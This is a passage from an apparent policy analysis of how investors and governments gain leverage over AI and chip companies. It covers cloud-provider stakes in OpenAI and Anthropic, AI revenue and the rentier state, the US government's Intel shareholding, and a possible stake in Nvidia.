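Amazon takes a real risk in the deal, and OpenAI gets real computing capacity. But part of Amazon's cloud revenue now comes from a customer that Amazon funds, which makes demand look more independent than it is. If OpenAI failed, Amazon would lose both the customer and the value of its stake. While valuations are rising, stakes in customers also inflate a supplier's profits. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a pretax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake in Anthropic, another large cloud customer, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*.

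The deal also shows how an investor's leverage can change. GeekWire found in the companies' filings that Amazon did not have to pay the last $35 billion until OpenAI listed on the stock market or reached a milestone that the companies kept secret. The commitment would lapse if their wider collaboration agreement ended, so OpenAI had a strong financial reason to avoid a dispute. By July 31 Amazon had paid in full, although OpenAI had not listed. Amazon did not explain whether OpenAI had reached the milestone or Amazon had used its right to pay early. Amazon can no longer threaten to withhold that money. It still supplies computing that OpenAI would struggle to replace, but it now also has $50 billion invested in OpenAI that it could lose if the company failed.

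### Investors linked to Gulf states

MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, helped lead OpenAI's March round, and a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates joined the November round. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026 as part of a $20 billion round. After xAI's merger with SpaceX, Humain expected to receive SpaceX shares in exchange for its xAI shares.

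A pension fund mainly wants a return, but a state may also want data centres on its own territory, early access to new models or favourable treatment in an AI assistant's answers. It could make its next investment conditional on any of these. This possibility is a reason to want disclosure, but it is not evidence that either country has made such a demand.

Public information suggests that MGX and Humain have little formal control over the companies they invested in. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Nairametrics' account of the deals mentions a board seat or veto for either investor. If Humain's stake is still worth what it paid, it is less than 0.2% of SpaceX, which was valued at about $1.77 trillion when it listed. Musk can outvote all the other SpaceX shareholders combined. But OpenAI's announcement did not give the size or terms of MGX's investment. A side agreement on access to information,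 future funding rounds or the location of data centres could matter more than any vote that comes with the shares.

A stock market listing does not necessarily reveal who a company's foreign investors are. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's prospectus, the document it published for share buyers, generally leaves out the names of investors with less than 5% of the company. At the listing price, a 5% stake was worth about $55 billion. GIC, a state investment fund in Singapore, has reportedly invested far less, $4.5 billion.

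### When money does not bring control

Many of a listed company's shareholders never try to influence it. Index funds buy whatever shares are in a market index, in fixed proportions, and cannot easily sell in protest. By the end of 2026, they may buy up to 30% of the shares that Anthropic offered, according to an estimate in *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). Nasdaq now lets very large companies into its main index after 15 trading days instead of three months. Whitehead argues that these automatic purchases weaken the fund managers who might otherwise demand changes before buying. Listing spreads ownership among many more people, but it can leave founders more secure if they already have a majority of the votes.

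Competition between funders does more to free a developer. Microsoft once had a right of first refusal over OpenAI's compute, meaning OpenAI had to offer it the business before going to another provider. OpenAI also could not develop products jointly with other companies. Microsoft gave up these rights in October 2025, and a few months later Amazon made its deal. In return, OpenAI promised Microsoft it would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, which made OpenAI more dependent on Microsoft in a different way.

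There are also few competing funders, and Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that fell out with one of them could turn to the others, but hardly anyone else can invest tens of billions of dollars. Most investors able to do so also sell it chips or cloud services.

xAI can draw on its parent's other businesses. SpaceX's satellite internet service made an operating profit of $4.42 billion in 2025, which helped to pay for $12.7 billion of capital spending on AI. But the US government accounts for a fifth of SpaceX's revenue, so a founder whom no shareholder can remove may still have good reason to keep officials happy.

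### Living on customers' money

Anthropic depends much less on its next investor than OpenAI does. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). With adjustments like those OpenAI makes, it had a profit of 15% of revenue. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) points out that the two companies' revenue figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. This difference cannot explain the gap in losses, because counting the partners' share adds the same amount to revenue and to costs.

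Anthropic could therefore survive for some time if an investor refused it money. By the end of June it had raised $141 billion, and in September it still had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its listing and a private sale of shares then brought in $107 billion more.

Anthropic's freedom from investors has limits. Five customers supplied a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the same rate. Anthropic can cover the first year's payments from its reserves, but it needs either rapid growth or new investors to make the later ones.

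Investors can change their minds quickly. Prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion in early October 2026, but by November some were considering $1.1 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Money was still plentiful, as both companies' November fundraising showed. If funding became scarce, a developer with OpenAI's losses would have few sources of money. One would be its own government, which can lend, guarantee loans, sign large contracts or buy shares, as the US government has done with the chipmaker Intel. Officials could then attach conditions that private investors had been unable to impose.

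A rescue by one of the big cloud companies might not keep an AI developer free of state influence either. Tan and Thelen (2025), in *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition*, argue that these companies have become more accommodating towards governments because they cannot move their data centres to another country. A developer that relied on one of them for both money and compute could come under political pressure through that company, even if no official had ever contacted the developer.

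## What happens when governments live on AI revenue

Governments may one day need money from AI companies as badly as AI companies now need it from investors. Most governments today rely mainly on taxes from their people. They gain from good schools and healthy workers, because people who earn more pay more tax. They also have reason to keep taxpayers fairly content, because forcing millions of unwilling people to pay is expensive.

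If AI took over most work, wages and the taxes on them would shrink, while profits would grow at the companies that owned the AI. A government that taxed those profits might be richer than before, but improving its schools would bring in little extra revenue. It would also depend on a few companies, whose managers could threaten to invest elsewhere. Those companies would depend on officials for permits, electricity and protection from anyone who wanted to break them up. Officials and managers would have stronger reasons to please each other than to please the public.

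### From oil states to AI

Political scientists first developed this argument for oil. A rentier state gets most of its income from natural resources or other outside sources rather than from taxing its people's work. Hossein Mahdavy applied the term to Iran in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the theory in the 1980s. Rulers with oil money have less need to bargain with taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and rich families. The resource curse is the broader claim that countries rich in resources tend to have slower growth, more poverty and less democracy than they otherwise would.

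Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the theory to AI in 2025 and called the result the intelligence curse. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people earn them money and can threaten their power. AI that replaced workers would remove the first reason and weaken the second. They expect this to be worse than the oil version, because an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries, and its oil may run out, which gives it some reason to develop other industries.

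They also reject the reply that some jobs are safe because customers will always prefer a human. Parents may well want a human teacher, but a government that earned nothing from educated workers would have little financial reason to fund schools, and parents without wages could not pay for them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats tax as one of several things states need from citizens, along with soldiers, police and officials. It draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need made states more responsive to citizens. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. On this view, elections are the most visible source of citizens' influence, but perhaps not the largest.

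Citizens can lose that influence without anyone planning a takeover. Companies and ministries adopt AI because their competitors do, and companies that grow rich from it can spend some of the money on changing policy in their favour. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a similar breakdown of democratic institutions but calls it a tail risk, meaning an extreme and unlikely outcome.

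### How much US revenue could come from AI today

A simple formula separates the two kinds of revenue:

R = (t × W) + (s × A) + O

A government's total revenue is R = tW + sA + O, where W is all the wages in the country, t is the average tax rate on them, A is the profits of AI companies, s is the tax rate on those profits, and O is revenue from everything else. The argument is about what happens as taxes on AI profits (sA) replace taxes on wages (tW).

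The Joint Economic Committee's *June 2026 Fiscal Update* (2026) gives the latest full breakdown of US federal receipts, covering the 12 months to June 2026.

| Source | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 2,792 | 51.9% |
| Social insurance and retirement taxes | 1,783 | 33.1% |
| Corporation income taxes | 365 | 6.8% |
| Customs duties | 250 | 4.6% |
| Other | 188 | 3.5% |
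| Total | 5,378 | 100% |

Individual income tax falls on wages, dividends, business income and gains from selling shares. If we assume that 70% of this tax comes from wages, then t × W is about $3.7 trillion, or roughly 70% of all revenue.

The receipts do not separate AI companies from other companies. But even if AI companies had paid all corporation tax, s × A would be only 6.8% of federal receipts, and the true figure is much lower because banks, shops and drug makers pay this tax too. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate. Both made operating losses that quarter, but even if all of their revenue were profit, taxing it at the federal rate of 21% would bring in $23 billion a year, or 0.4% of federal receipts. AI's full contribution is larger than these two developers' figures suggest, because Nvidia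 and the hyperscalers make large profits and AI also adds to individual income tax when employees and investors sell shares.

Drago and Laine suggest comparing countries' revenue with that of known resource states. They put oil at about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. To supply 30% of today's US federal revenue at a 21% tax rate, AI profits would have to reach about $7.7 trillion a year, which is roughly a quarter of US GDP and about 70 times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two companies' revenue tripled every year, it would reach that level in about four years. Profits would take longer, and growth that fast becomes harder as a company gets bigger.

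Corporation tax revenue, however, is currently falling. It was $381 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, about $70 billion less than the year before, according to UA.News' *US budget deficit rises to nearly $2 trillion in fiscal year 2026*. The American Action Forum's *Debt and Deficit Lack of Progress Report* (2026) attributes an earlier part of the fall to a new tax law that, among other things, lets companies deduct more of what they invest. Companies can probably claim those deductions on chips and servers, so building data centres may be reducing tax revenue for now.

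The Congressional Budget Office does not expect AI companies to take over the tax burden soon. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (February 2026), it projects that individual income and payroll taxes will still supply 83% of federal revenue in 2036, and corporation tax 7%. The forecast does not appear to allow for a collapse in wages, so it is weak evidence against one.

### If wages fell by half

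In an invented country, AI replaces many workers. National income rises from $1,000 billion to $1,500 billion a year, but wages fall from 60% of it to 20%. The government taxes both wages and AI profits at 25%, and its other revenue stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 300 |
| AI profits | 20 | 800 |
| Tax on wages | 150 | 75 |
| Tax on AI profits | 5 | 200 |
| Other revenue | 45 | 45 |
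| Total revenue | 200 | 320 |

The government's revenue rises by 60% while wages halve. If four companies share the AI profits equally, each pays $50 billion in tax, two-thirds of what all the country's workers pay combined.

Suppose the government can spend $1.2 billion a year on a training programme that raises wages by 1%. Before the change, the programme adds $6 billion to wages and $1.5 billion to tax revenue, so the government gains $0.3 billion. After the change, total wages are half as large, so the programme adds only $3 billion to wages and $0.75 billion to tax revenue. The government now loses $0.45 billion, even though workers still earn far more from the programme than it costs.

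A $1.2 billion electricity subsidy that raises AI profits by 1% has the opposite result, bringing in $0.05 billion of tax before the change and $2 billion after. After the change, a finance minister who cared only about revenue would close the training centres and subsidise the data centres. Few ministers care only about revenue, so the outcome depends on how much a government's sources of money affect its treatment of people. The best evidence on that comes from oil.

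### What oil did to democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, both inside and outside the Middle East, even after he accounted for other differences such as income. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but other commodity exports did not.

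Ross also tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each. The first is that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, which dampens demands for democracy. The second is that they can pay for stronger security forces. The third is that growth based on oil does not bring the social changes, such as wider education, that often come before democracy. The first explanation is closest to the argument about AI revenue.

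Comparisons between countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia and Sweden differ in much more than oil. So in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases starting before they had a large oil or mining industry. One measure was the percentage of government revenue that came from oil, gas and minerals, which is very close to what the AI argument is about. They found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as that percentage rose, or to fall behind similar countries without resources. At least the second would be expected if resource money made rulers less accountable. Many of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

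Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Many governments then nationalised the industry and began to collect that profit themselves. Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil had hindered democracy since about 1980, but not before.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent tried three measures of democracy and several statistical methods, and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin America's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that the region's dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning's explanation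 is that oil money makes rich people less afraid that voters will tax them, so they have less reason to support a coup.

These results may conflict less than they seem to, because oil money could make dictatorships last longer without doing much harm to democracies. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic were not affected. If AI money worked the same way, it would do more to keep China's government in power than to end elections in the United States.

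If Andersen and Ross are right in their reply, oil did much more harm when governments collected the profits than when companies kept them. By the same reasoning, AI companies that paid little tax would not create a rentier state, but they would keep the money and could use it to influence officials.

### Norway, Alaska and two dictatorships

Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. It had little corruption, a capable civil service and newspapers that watched the government closely. After finding oil, it saved much of the money in a public wealth fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Norwegians also still pay substantial taxes on their income and spending, so the government has continued to depend on them for revenue.

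Alaska went further in relying on oil revenue. It abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax. It pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, which gives them a direct interest in how politicians manage the money. Alaskans still vote governors out of office. But Alaska is a poor test of what oil does to a country, because it belongs to a larger democracy. A governor who cancelled an election would face the federal courts and would have no army to match the federal one.

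Oman and Equatorial Guinea had no such protection. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared them because both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

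The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent a good deal of their oil money on public services without giving citizens the power to remove their rulers. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI companies on the tokens (small pieces of text) their models process, wrongly lists both among countries whose people mostly live in abject poverty.

Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich autocrats spend on the public when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power during a rebellion in the south of the country. Drago and Laine accept that this has happened, but doubt that it would last in an autocracy with advanced AI, because surveillance and cheap autonomous weapons could make revolts hopeless. Neither financial interest nor fear of revolt would then give the ruler a reason to keep paying for hospitals.

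### Where AI differs from oil

Voting can protect people's benefits even when they pay little tax. Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve retired people, took about 38% of US federal spending in the year to June 2026, according to the Joint Economic Committee. The government will not earn most of that money back through taxes on higher wages. It keeps paying partly because older people vote in large numbers, and politicians who threaten their benefits tend to lose support. People who had never found a job could not make the same claim to support, since most retired people paid into these programmes while they worked and feel they have earned the benefits. Votes also protect people only while officials count them honestly and leaders obey the result, which would be less certain if AI had replaced many of the officials and soldiers who could refuse to help a leader cheat.

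AI development and profits are also easier to move abroad than oil production. A government can tax an oil field heavily because the oil will still be there next year, and Norway takes 78% of oil companies' profits. An AI developer can train its next model in another country, or arrange for a foreign subsidiary to own the software and receive the profits. Suppose the four companies in the invented country threatened to do this and got their tax rate cut from 25% to 10%. Revenue would fall from $320 billion to $200 billion, the same as before AI, but the government would still depend on the companies for 40% of it. The companies would have a harder time threatening to move data centres they had already built.

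Countries without large AI companies could be worse off. They would lose wage taxes as work moved to foreign AI systems, and would have few AI profits to tax instead. Drago and Laine's curse applies to governments that have AI revenue to live on. Many governments might not have it, and might have to choose between cutting services and asking a richer country for help.

How a government collects the money also affects how much it depends on each company. Oil ministers have often negotiated terms field by field, which gives them many chances to trade favours. A profits tax set by law at one rate for every company leaves less to negotiate. But if four companies pay most of the tax, legislators will still know whom they are taxing, and those companies will lobby over deductions.

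A government could avoid much of its dependence on AI companies for revenue by taxing what people buy. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) conclude in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that if AI displaces human labour, consumption taxes may become the main source of revenue. Millions of shoppers would pay such a tax through many sellers, so no single company could withhold much of it. But people without wages would need dividends or government payments to buy things, and if the government paid them, part of the tax would be its own money coming back.

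The two economists expect that AI could eventually erode consumption taxes too, as people account for less of the economy's spending. In a shorter article, *The future of tax policy*, they suggest that governments might then tax the resources that AI systems accumulate, which would bring back the dependence on AI that a consumption tax avoids. The token tax in *Position* has the same drawback. *Position* calls for legislators to act soon, while governments still have a reason to care about citizens, but the more money the tax raised, the more those governments would rely on AI companies.

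## Government shareholdings in chip and AI companies

A government can also share in the profits of AI companies by owning part of them. A tax applies to every company under the same law, but officials choose which companies to invest in and negotiate each deal separately. The government may then own shares in companies that it also regulates, subsidises and buys from. The largest such deal in the United States so far gave the government a claim to nearly a tenth of Intel, a struggling chipmaker with its own factories.

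### How the Intel deal came about

The government already owed Intel money under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that funds chip manufacturing in the United States. In November 2024, the Commerce Department agreed to pay Intel up to $7.865 billion as it built and ran factories. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, called the agreement "ironclad". By the end of June 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion of this money and had earned another $850 million that the department had not yet paid. A second programme, Secure Enclave, was to provide about $3.2 billion for making defence and intelligence chips. These details come from *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), in which an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sues Intel's directors and the Commerce Department on the company's behalf.

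President Trump had urged Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act. On August 7, 2025, after a senator questioned the Chinese investments of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, Trump demanded that Tan resign immediately. Tan went to the White House four days later. Trump later said he had told Tan that the United States should have 10% of Intel, and that Tan had said he would consider it. Intel signed the deal on August 22.

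Unsealed documents from the lawsuit describe an August 18 call between Zinsner and David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer. According to Intel's records, Shapiro warned against "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said Trump expected to announce the deal that Friday. He said that the board could refuse, but that he could not predict the consequences and the board should weigh the benefits of "having a friend in this administration". The Los Angeles Times column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give ...* quotes the warning. *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, Attack of the Fanboy's summary of a WIRED report, adds that Shapiro mentioned help with customers.

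Paisner alleges that this was extortion, that no law let the government demand the shares, and that the directors gave in without properly examining the deal. Intel's lawyers reply that there was some negotiation and that the deal made the remaining grants available immediately. The Commerce Department says the CHIPS Act gives it discretion over funding terms. The department had the case moved to a federal court in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026), and the defendants asked for its dismissal in May. Press accounts from late November do not report a ruling.

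Intel's own record of the call is stronger evidence than Paisner's description of it, though it gives only one side's account. Intel was also in a poor position to refuse, even without a threat. It had lost $16.6 billion in one quarter of 2024, and suing for the grants would probably have taken longer than it could comfortably wait. Paisner points out that even Skadden, the law firm advising Intel, had promised the administration $100 million of free legal work a few months earlier.

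### What each side received

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to its investors, divides the exchange into two parts.

| | Money for Intel | Shares for the government | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants, paid early | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave, paid over time | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million, held back | $20.00 |
| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 |

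The total came to 9.9% of Intel. The shares held back are in escrow, and the government receives them only as it makes the matching payments. It received about 24 million of them in the first nine months of 2026, according to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. If the programme ends before Intel has received all the money, the government gets half of the remaining shares without paying for them and loses its claim to the rest.

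Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion and boasted that the government had paid nothing for them. The truth of that claim depends on whether Intel would have received the grants anyway. If Intel was certain to get the money, it received little more than faster payment and fewer conditions in exchange for the shares. If the administration would never have paid the grants, Intel sold the shares at a discount of about a fifth.

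Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for August 27, the day the deal closed, reported that the company no longer had to share cash from very profitable projects with the government, meet workforce requirements beyond those in law, or reach project milestones to receive the grants. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on the projects. It still could not spend the grants on dividends or share buybacks, and limits on expanding in certain foreign countries remained. A critical letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) said that Intel had received billions without meaningful conditions.

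The government has no seat on Intel's board and no right to inside information. It must vote as the board recommends, except on proposals that would break the agreement or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. Paisner objects that this gives the directors extra votes. If the government voted its full 9.9% stake for the board, shareholders who wanted new directors would need more than 55% of the other votes.

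The government also received a warrant, a right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for customers, falls below 51% within five years. At the December 1, 2026 share price of $62.54, the warrant would then be worth about $10 billion. That value would come at the expense of other shareholders, so Intel has a strong reason to keep its factories.

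### Influence without a board seat

A private investor with a tenth of Intel and no board seat could complain or sell, but the US government can also change tariffs, refuse an export licence, place orders or hold back a grant. The voting agreement doesn't restrict any of these powers. Intel told its investors that the powers, combined with the stake, might limit its choice of future deals.

Officials can also use their powers over other companies to help Intel. In August 2025, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, visited the White House to ask for a tariff exemption. Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly pressed him to have Apple's chips made in Intel's factories. Apple got the exemption, and ten months later Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel, which was still unconfirmed in August 2026. Lincicome (2026) describes these events in *The Government’s Intel Bet Was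 Even Worse Than Expected* and says Nvidia and SpaceX reportedly faced similar pressure. He is a vice president at the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes government shareholdings.

If Shapiro did threaten Intel, the deal began as political control of a firm. If officials then found customers for it, Intel also became a favoured firm. Other companies may help Intel even if no official asks them to. CTech reports that the deal gave Intel access to partners who might want to win the president's favour.

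The US government's stake in Intel also has disadvantages for the company. In March 2026, in a case involving a company partly owned by the Chinese government, the head of the US patent office said that government part-ownership could disqualify a company from challenging patents before the office's appeal board. Bloomberg Government's *Intel’s Deal With Trump Threatens Its Patent Defense Strategy* (2026) notes that Intel's opponents may now use the same argument. Intel also made 76% of its 2024 sales outside the United States, where governments may be more suspicious of a company partly owned by Washington.

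### Choosing between two bids

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, asks who gets the contract if the Pentagon owns shares in one supplier and another offers a better price. Suppose a ministry owns 10% of Merrowby, which is worth $5 billion. The ministry wants a transcription service for public hospitals. Merrowby bids $100 million, and a rival offers an equally good service for $90 million.

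If Merrowby would make a $20 million profit on the contract, the ministry's share would be $2 million. That is less than the extra $10 million the ministry would pay, so even a ministry that cared only about money should choose the rival.

But investors may take the contract as a sign that Merrowby will win future ones. If Merrowby's value rose by 4%, or $200 million, the ministry's shares would gain $20 million on paper, and the minister could claim that accepting the more expensive bid had made taxpayers a net $10 million. This gain depends on investors expecting more favouritism, whereas the hospitals have actually spent the extra $10 million. If the rival stops bidding, Merrowby can also charge more next time.

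The shareholding also creates problems for an honest official. Newspapers may report that she lost public money if she chooses the rival and Merrowby's shares fall. If she chooses Merrowby because its service is better, the rival has good reason to doubt her motives.

L3Harris may be a real case of such favouritism. The Pentagon invested $1 billion in its rocket-motor business, and three months later the administration and Lockheed Martin gave L3Harris two contracts that the company called its largest to date. Lincicome treats this as favouritism, but the timing alone cannot show that, because the Pentagon may have invested in L3Harris for the same reason it wanted the rocket motors.

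### Counting the stakes

The Cato Institute counts 41 companies in which the second Trump administration has acquired a stake or announced plans to. Of these deals, 15 had closed, 4 had partly closed and 22 had only been announced. The CBS News headline *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* therefore overstates the total, since at most 19 deals had given the government anything, and even a closed deal may give it only a warrant.

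Cato counts each company once, however many agencies have invested in it. It leaves out stakes in projects rather than companies, such as the Pentagon's investment in a gallium plant at an Alcoa refinery in Australia. It also excludes investments by the International Development Finance Corporation, which Congress authorised in 2018 to buy shares.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* includes that agency's deals and counts deals rather than companies. In July 2026 it listed 30 deals worth $26.7 billion. The companies in these counts are in industries such as chips, critical minerals, steel, nuclear power and quantum computing. White House advisers have also discussed stakes in AI developers, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*, and OpenAI has offered the government one.

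The U.S. government publishes no complete list of its shareholdings. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, found them scattered across at least four agencies. Federal budget rules record share purchases as spending but provide little means of recording the shares' later value. An outsider who wanted to check whether a regulator had favoured a company partly owned by the government would first have to work out which companies the government holds shares in.

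### Golden shares, small stakes and rescues

Unlike its Intel stake, the government's golden share in U.S. Steel gives officials a veto over some company decisions but no share of the profits. They obtained it in 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel, and used it that year to stop U.S. Steel from ending production at an old plant in Illinois. Workers there may well have been grateful, but the company had to bear the cost of continuing production, and the government bore none of it as an owner.

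China's special management shares give the state a formal say in a company through a very small stake. In 2021 a company owned by Chinese state bodies took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent, along with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The 1% would earn the state very little, so the board seat mattered more.

In India, the government was expected in mid-2026 to take 1 to 2% of Sarvam, an Indian AI company, in return for a subsidy covering 40% of a 2.47 billion rupee bill for six months' use of Nvidia chips. The stake is similar in size to the Chinese one, but its purpose was to recover public money. The Indian Express article *The Indian government should not invest in AI companies* warns that the ministry responsible would write the rules for AI and hand out subsidised compute while the government owned shares in one of the companies competing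 for that compute. Other departments also buy from such companies. The article proposes a repayable advance instead, which would recover the money without making the government an owner.

During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the US government acquired stakes in hundreds of banks and other financial companies, and in 2009 it became a part-owner of the carmakers General Motors and Chrysler. Then, too, the government owned part of what it regulated. But Congress had authorised the $700 billion rescue fund and set up a special inspector general and an oversight panel to monitor it, and the stakes were meant to be temporary. Even so, the inspector general told Congress in 2009 that taxpayers were not learning what companies did with the money.

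Congress has not voted on the recent stakes. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, argues that they differ from past bailouts because they are bids for control with no exit strategy. This is less true of the Intel stake than of some others because Intel badly needed money, although the government gave Intel no more than it had already promised.

### The case for government ownership

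The simplest argument for the Intel stake is that taxpayers who help a company should share in its success. Lutnick said the government had already committed the money and would now get equity in return (GBH, 2025). At the December 1 share price, all 433.3 million shares were worth $27.1 billion, three times what the government agreed to pay, and the roughly 300 million it had received by late September were worth about $19 billion. The original grants would almost certainly have returned far less.

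But this gain exists only on paper. The full stake was worth $61.7 billion at Intel's peak on June 30, then lost 56% of its value in five months. Since August 2026 the agreement has allowed the government to sell, though only in offerings to a wide range of investors. Lincicome doubts that it will, because a sale might prompt private investors to sell too. While the government holds the shares, officials have a reason to push up the price and unusual means of doing so. Cato calculated in August that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less if it had only kept pace with the chip industry over the previous year. Lincicome attributes much of the difference to political support, while accepting that Tan's changes to the company also helped. So part of the government's gain may come from the favouritism that critics object to.

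Supply security is a stronger argument for government shareholdings. More than 90% of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and Intel is the only US-based company that can make them. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* argues that public capital can keep production going where private companies cannot compete with subsidised foreign ones. Taylor-Kale (2026), a former defence official, agrees in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground* that government stakes could be useful, although she thinks the current deals may be illegal. She points out that the United States led the world in rare-earth magnets in the 1990s and now depends on China for them.

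This argument supports some parts of the Intel deal better than others. Early payment helped Intel when it was short of money, and the warrant discourages it from selling its factories. But the original grants already supported American chip production, with milestones that tied payment to progress on the factories. The government gave up those milestones, and shares alone do not oblige Intel to build anything. Officials who want chips from a particular supplier can also sign a long-term contract, as Holtz-Eakin recommends.

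CSIS thinks the passive voting terms on the government's Intel shares ease some fears of government influence. The terms make it hard for officials to replace Intel's directors or force a strategy through a shareholder vote. But they don't limit the government's use of tariffs, licences or purchasing, which are more powerful ways of influencing Intel.

### A possible stake in Nvidia

Trump said in a CNBC interview on November 23, 2026, that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but was worried about a lawsuit. A day later, he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. On December 1, Semafor reported that Trump had raised the idea privately and that senior officials said people should take it seriously. He had not yet proposed it to Nvidia, and no size, price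 or date has emerged.

The arguments for the Intel stake mostly fail for Nvidia, which doesn't need public money and whose chips already dominate the market. It is also unclear what the government would exchange for shares, because The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that the government has not given Nvidia grants like Intel's. The government could buy the shares at the market price, but a large stake would be very expensive. It could instead ask for them in return for a favour, such as the export licences Nvidia needs to sell advanced chips to China.

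A stake would also give the government a financial reason to approve those sales, on top of the cut it already takes from some of them. Officials who blocked a chip export as too dangerous would reduce the value of the government's holding. If they approved it, nobody could be sure that they had based the decision on security.

Trump's personal investments make the conflict worse. He holds Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, according to CBS News. International Business Times UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* reports that his latest disclosure lists purchases of up to $265,000 in September. The White House says independent institutions manage his investments. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, regained his job in November after Trump intervened. Huang told senators on December 3 that he did not believe Trump expected anything in return and had not known that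 Trump owned Nvidia shares, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

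## Export licences, approvals and contracts as tools of pressure

A government can direct a company without owning shares in it if the company needs something officials can withhold, such as an export licence, a grid connection or a contract renewal. The pressure is greatest when an official has wide discretion and courts would be slow to correct her. The company then has good reason to do what it thinks she wants before she orders anything.

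Merrowby was in this position when the minister's aide called about its grid connection. Suppose each month of delay would cost Merrowby $50 million, changing its news summaries would cost $5 million in lost subscriptions, and a court would need a year to make the ministry act. Merrowby could lose $600 million before it won its case, so it saves money on average by complying if it sees even a 1% chance that the aide is serious. If a court could rule within a week, the delay would cost only about $12 million, and Merrowby would do better to refuse unless it thought that chance was above 40%.

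Once Merrowby has complied, it has no refused permit to show a judge, and the aide can truthfully say that the ministry ordered nothing. Threats over contracts are even harder to prove, because a government, like any customer, may change suppliers for ordinary reasons. Anthropic was able to challenge its designation by the Pentagon as a supply-chain risk partly because the designation was a formal decision.

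### A test for coercion

Five questions help to separate regulation from coercion:

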